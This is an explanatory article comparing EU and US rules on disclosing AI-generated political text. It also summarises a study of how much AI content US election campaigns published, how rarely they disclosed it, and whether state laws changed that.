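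Providers must mark their systems' output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Claude's watermark is one way of doing this. The duty doesn't apply when a system only helps with standard editing or leaves the meaning of the user's text largely unchanged.

Deployers who publish text to inform the public on matters of public interest must include a visible notice if AI generated or altered it. A watermark isn't enough, because readers would need a special tool to find it.

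The sample comment would meet all the conditions for this notice if a deployer posted it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat text as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated people can read it. Under the guidelines, informing the public includes communicating opinions as well as facts, and public interest includes politics and economic policy. But the guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the law differently.

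Providers must also design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Under the guidelines, this duty covers bots on social networks, and AI agents should disclose whom they are acting for. An agent that reads a thread and posts its own replies would therefore have to identify itself. The duty doesn't apply when a person copies a model's reply into the thread, because the model isn't communicating directly with the other readers.

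### Short comments and the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes one way to comply, and signing it is voluntary. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the part for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, which makes Grok, isn't on the list. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them.

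The Code exempts texts under 200 tokens, such as the sample comment, from watermarking, but its drafters expect this limit to fall as methods improve.

The deployer's duty has no such limit. Under the Code, even a brief phrase needs a disclosure, although the notice can appear next to the text instead of in it. A political party might therefore have to label a comment that the model's maker didn't have to mark.

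The Code also lets providers restrict their text-watermark detectors to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, until the technology becomes more reliable. This is consistent with Anthropic's decision to offer detection only to selected organisations.

Open models remain a gap in the law as well as in the technology. Article 50 applies to finished AI systems even if they are free and open-source. But according to the European Commission's guidelines, developers who release only a model for others to build into a system have no duty to mark its output, though the Commission encourages them to make marking easier.

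### When human review removes the label

A deployer can leave out the notice if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

Under the guidelines, the reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance of the text, including its facts. Correcting the spelling isn't enough, and neither is having a second AI system do the review. If an AI system makes substantive changes after the reviewer has approved the text, the exception no longer applies. The publisher must also make the contact details of whoever is responsible easy to find.

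For the sample comment, a reviewer would have to look up the permit statistics, find the 2022 study and work out what the minister admitted. The exception therefore rewards publishers for checking claims, although Article 50 otherwise concerns a text's origin, not its accuracy. The Code's drafters write that the label is not meant to inform people about "the trustworthiness of the content".

It will be hard to verify that the review took place. Signatories that aren't already subject to media standards must have a written review policy and identify the person responsible, but the Code doesn't require them to document the review of each text. So a regulator could confirm that a press office has a policy without finding out whether anyone checked the 31%.

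### Three people post the same comment

Suppose that a model wrote the sample comment and that the rent cap is in a European city. Whether the comment needs a label then depends on who posts it:

| Poster | Duty to label | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retired property manager | None | Posting on behalf of a party or company |
| Party press office | Yes | A proper factual review and editorial responsibility |
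| Covert account run by a foreign agency | Yes, if it expects European readers | The same exception, which would require it to identify itself |

The property manager has no duty because the AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that the exemption covers even someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. The exemption would apply whether a model had translated the property manager's comment or invented all of it, including the 60 flats.

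The boundary is less clear for a landlord who still rents out flats. Under the guidelines, an activity that regularly earns money is professional, but they don't cover whether arguing online about a law that affects that income is part of the business. A party volunteer who posts on the party's instructions is a clearer case, because the party is the deployer and has the duty to label.

If the party keeps control of the work, the press office can't avoid its duty by hiring a freelancer. If the party orders a campaign from an agency and leaves all decisions about AI to the agency, the agency becomes the deployer. In either case, the review should catch the sample comment's claim about managing 60 flats. A press office hasn't done that, so an honest reviewer would have to delete the sentence or find the person who did.

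The foreign agency has a legal duty to label the comment because Article 50 also applies to deployers outside the EU who foresee that people in the EU will see the output. But an agency that hides its identity is unlikely to attach a label, and a European regulator may never find out whom to fine. The platform has no duty under Article 50 to label the comment, since a site that only hosts other people's text isn't a deployer. The Commission does encourage platforms to preserve existing marks and labels.

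Researchers may also be exempt, because the AI Act excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A team that repeated the Zurich experiment in the EU might therefore not have to label its comments, though research ethics and data protection law would still apply.

### Dates, fines and enforcement

The duty to label text applied from 2 August 2026, with no transition period. Text that a model wrote in July 2026 needs a label if a deployer published it on or after 2 August, but not if it was already public before that date. Only the marking duty had a transition period, which gave providers of systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to mark their output and make the marks detectable.

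Breaking either duty can lead to a fine of up to €15 million. For a company, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, so one with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so a consultancy with a turnover of €1 million could be fined up to €30,000.

National authorities do most of the enforcement, while the EU's AI Office mainly handles systems whose provider also makes the underlying model. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a national authority, so a reader could report a party's unlabelled comment. The authority would still need evidence that a model wrote it. The comment is too short for Pangram's website to check or for the Code's watermarking rule to apply, so the best evidence would probably come from the press office's records.

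### What American laws cover

American rules come mostly from the states. Gueorguieva and colleagues list 26 states that passed laws on AI-generated election content between 2019 and 2025. Texas and Minnesota prohibit certain content, while the other 24 require disclosure. Sixteen of the laws apply only during a set period around an election, most often the 90 days before it. Penalties range from a lawsuit by the affected candidate to as much as five years in prison in Mississippi.

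The researchers describe nearly all of the disclosure laws as targeting "materially deceptive" content, but in their own table they classify at least 16 of the 26 laws as explicitly limited to deception and nine as not.

Oregon's definition shows why such laws may not cover ordinary text. It depends on whether a reasonable person would get a materially different impression from "the unaltered, original version of the image, audio recording or video recording". A faked video of the housing minister admitting that rent caps reduce repairs could meet this test. If the admission never happened, the sentence "The housing minister admitted this in March 2023" is false, but there is no original recording to compare it with. A correct permit figure written by a model isn't deceptive. Laws that don't mention deception may also be limited to pictures, sound and video.

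California's bot-disclosure law, in force since July 2019, comes closer to covering comments. It prohibits using an automated account to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or voting a certain way. An account that clearly identifies itself as a bot doesn't break the law. A campaign's automated account would have to identify itself before arguing against a rent-cap measure on the ballot. A person who pastes a model's replies into a thread isn't running a bot in this sense, because a human decides what the account posts.

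California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, resembles the European marking duty but covers images, video and audio, not text. The legislature later postponed the act's start to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 took effect.

There is no general federal duty to disclose that AI wrote a political text. In October 2026, Representative Shontel Brown proposed a national label for campaign material. According to Gueorguieva and colleagues, it would apply to simulated or altered video and audio of candidates, so a written comment would still need no label.

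### What 12,977 candidates published

Gueorguieva and colleagues measured how much AI content political campaigns published. They started with 12,977 candidates for offices from mayor to US senator in the 2023 to 2025 elections and collected text and images from campaign websites, posts on X and emails. They found usable content for just over 7,000.

Pangram labelled 7.6% of the 29,996 text samples as "AI" or "Mixed". The share was 8.2% for posts on X, 7.5% for websites and 3.7% for emails. These are uncorrected detector results, and counting "Mixed" labels makes false positives more likely. The posts on X averaged only 125 tokens, so their figure is the least certain.

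To compare candidates, the researchers gave each one a score from 0 to 1. The text part is an average of Pangram's scores, weighted by length:

text score = (length 1 × AI score 1 + length 2 × AI score 2 + …) / total length

They then combined this with the share of images that a model classified as AI-generated, giving each text and each image equal weight. Suppose a candidate has a human-written page of 500 tokens, an AI-written post of 100 tokens and eight real photographs. The text score is 100/600, or about 0.17. Text makes up two of the ten items, so the overall score is 0.2 × 0.17, or about 0.03. For candidates who post many pictures, the overall score therefore depends mostly on the images.

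The averages rose for most offices:

| Office | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US House | 0.015 | 0.062 | 0.135 |
| State senates | 0.024 | 0.055 | 0.089 |
| State houses | 0.055 | 0.057 | 0.076 |
| Mayors | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.062 |

The only statistically significant rise was from 2024 to 2025 for the US House and the state legislatures, and from 2023 to 2024 for mayors.

The large increase in the US House rests on a 2025 figure that covers just 12 candidates in special elections, compared with 870 in 2024. The state figures have a similar problem, because 44 states elected legislators in 2024 and only two did in 2025, apart from special elections. Part of the rise could therefore reflect which states voted. On the other hand, the researchers collected many websites after the elections, and text that campaigns added later could have made the early scores too high, which would make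 the rise look smaller than it was. AI use probably increased, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

Challengers used more AI than incumbents, whose scores were about 20% lower. Gueorguieva and colleagues found no sign that the gap depended on campaign funding. Republicans scored only about 5% higher than Democrats.

### Almost nobody disclosed it

The researchers searched the campaigns' text for phrases that might disclose AI use and checked the results by hand. They found one statement, on one website, that the site contained AI-created content. It did not identify which parts. They also examined 505 posts on X with images that their model had classified as AI-generated. None had a disclosure from the candidate or a label from the platform.

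This silence shows that few campaigns disclose AI use voluntarily, but not that they broke the law. Most state laws didn't require them to disclose an AI-written policy page, and Gueorguieva and colleagues didn't judge whether particular posts were deceptive. One possible reason for the silence is that disclosure can hurt candidates. In a 2026 experiment by Matthew Dempsey, cited in the paper, voters found candidates less authentic and less trustworthy after seeing that their campaign material was made with AI.

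Spending reports added little information about campaigns' use of AI. The researchers found 129 candidates who had reported paying for AI tools, most often for contacting voters or other campaign logistics. For about half of them, the detectors found no AI content. A campaign can pay for AI without publishing its output, or publish text from a free chatbot without reporting any spending.

### Did the state laws make a difference?

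The study's abstract reports that candidates in states with AI laws didn't use measurably less AI. Its introduction mentions slightly lower use in federal races, and the results include both findings.

The main analysis compares AI use by candidates in each state before and after its law took effect, adjusting for nationwide changes from year to year. Fourteen states had data from both periods. Across all offices, the estimated effect was −0.018 (95% interval −0.059 to 0.023), so the laws might have reduced AI use somewhat or had no effect. For federal candidates, the estimate was −0.035 (95% interval −0.064 to −0.005). State and municipal candidates showed no detectable difference.

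The federal result is weaker than its interval suggests. Nearly all the federal candidates ran in 2024, so the before-and-after comparison probably depends on a few people in special elections. The estimated drop of 0.035 is also surprisingly large, at more than half the average score of 0.062 for US House candidates in 2024. Laws that mostly don't cover ordinary text seem unlikely to have had such an effect. The result held up in several alternative analyses, but most used much the same candidates.

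A simpler analysis in the same study gives a result in the opposite direction. After adjusting for party, funding and other differences, candidates in states with disclosure laws scored about 6% higher than those in states without them, and candidates in the two states with prohibitions scored about 15% higher. States where campaigns already used more AI may have been more likely to pass these laws, so the differences don't show that the laws increased AI use. Gueorguieva and colleagues don't claim that the laws caused any of them.

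### Should ordinary AI text need a label?

One argument for a broader duty is that regulators wouldn't have to decide what is deceptive. Under the European rule, a party must label its AI-written comment even if every figure is correct, unless someone has properly reviewed it. The European Commission also argues that people need to know where content comes from to make informed decisions, and that AI makes large-scale manipulation possible. A law against deceptive content doesn't cover 30 accurate comments that one campaign presents as the views of 30 landlords.

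Free speech is the main legal objection to disclosure laws in the United States. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets after the state fined a woman for handing out unsigned ones against a school tax. A comment against rent caps is the same kind of speech. An AI label is less intrusive than a name, but it would still force writers to add to a lawful political message. Even laws against deceptive content can fail for similar reasons. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of California's law on deceptive election content after the creator of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued.

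The Supreme Court has been more willing to accept disclosure rules for organised campaigning. In *Citizens United* (2010), it upheld a requirement that certain political advertisements identify who was responsible for them. A labelling duty for parties and paid campaigns would therefore probably have a better chance in court than one that applied to everyone. It would also be closer to the European rule, which avoids much of the free-speech problem by exempting private individuals.

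Enforcement is harder to solve because a regulator can demand records from a party's press office but not from an account whose owner it can't identify. A broader duty would therefore mostly affect organisations that already publish under their own names. If labels also make voters trust a candidate less, campaigns that comply would be at a disadvantage against those that don't.

Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that campaigns itemise their spending on AI and explain what they used it for. They also want platforms to share data on AI-generated content with regulators and researchers. Itemised reports would make a campaign's claims about its AI use easier to check, because invoices are firmer evidence than a detector's score. The reports wouldn't reveal a comment that a staff member wrote with a free chatbot and posted from a personal account.
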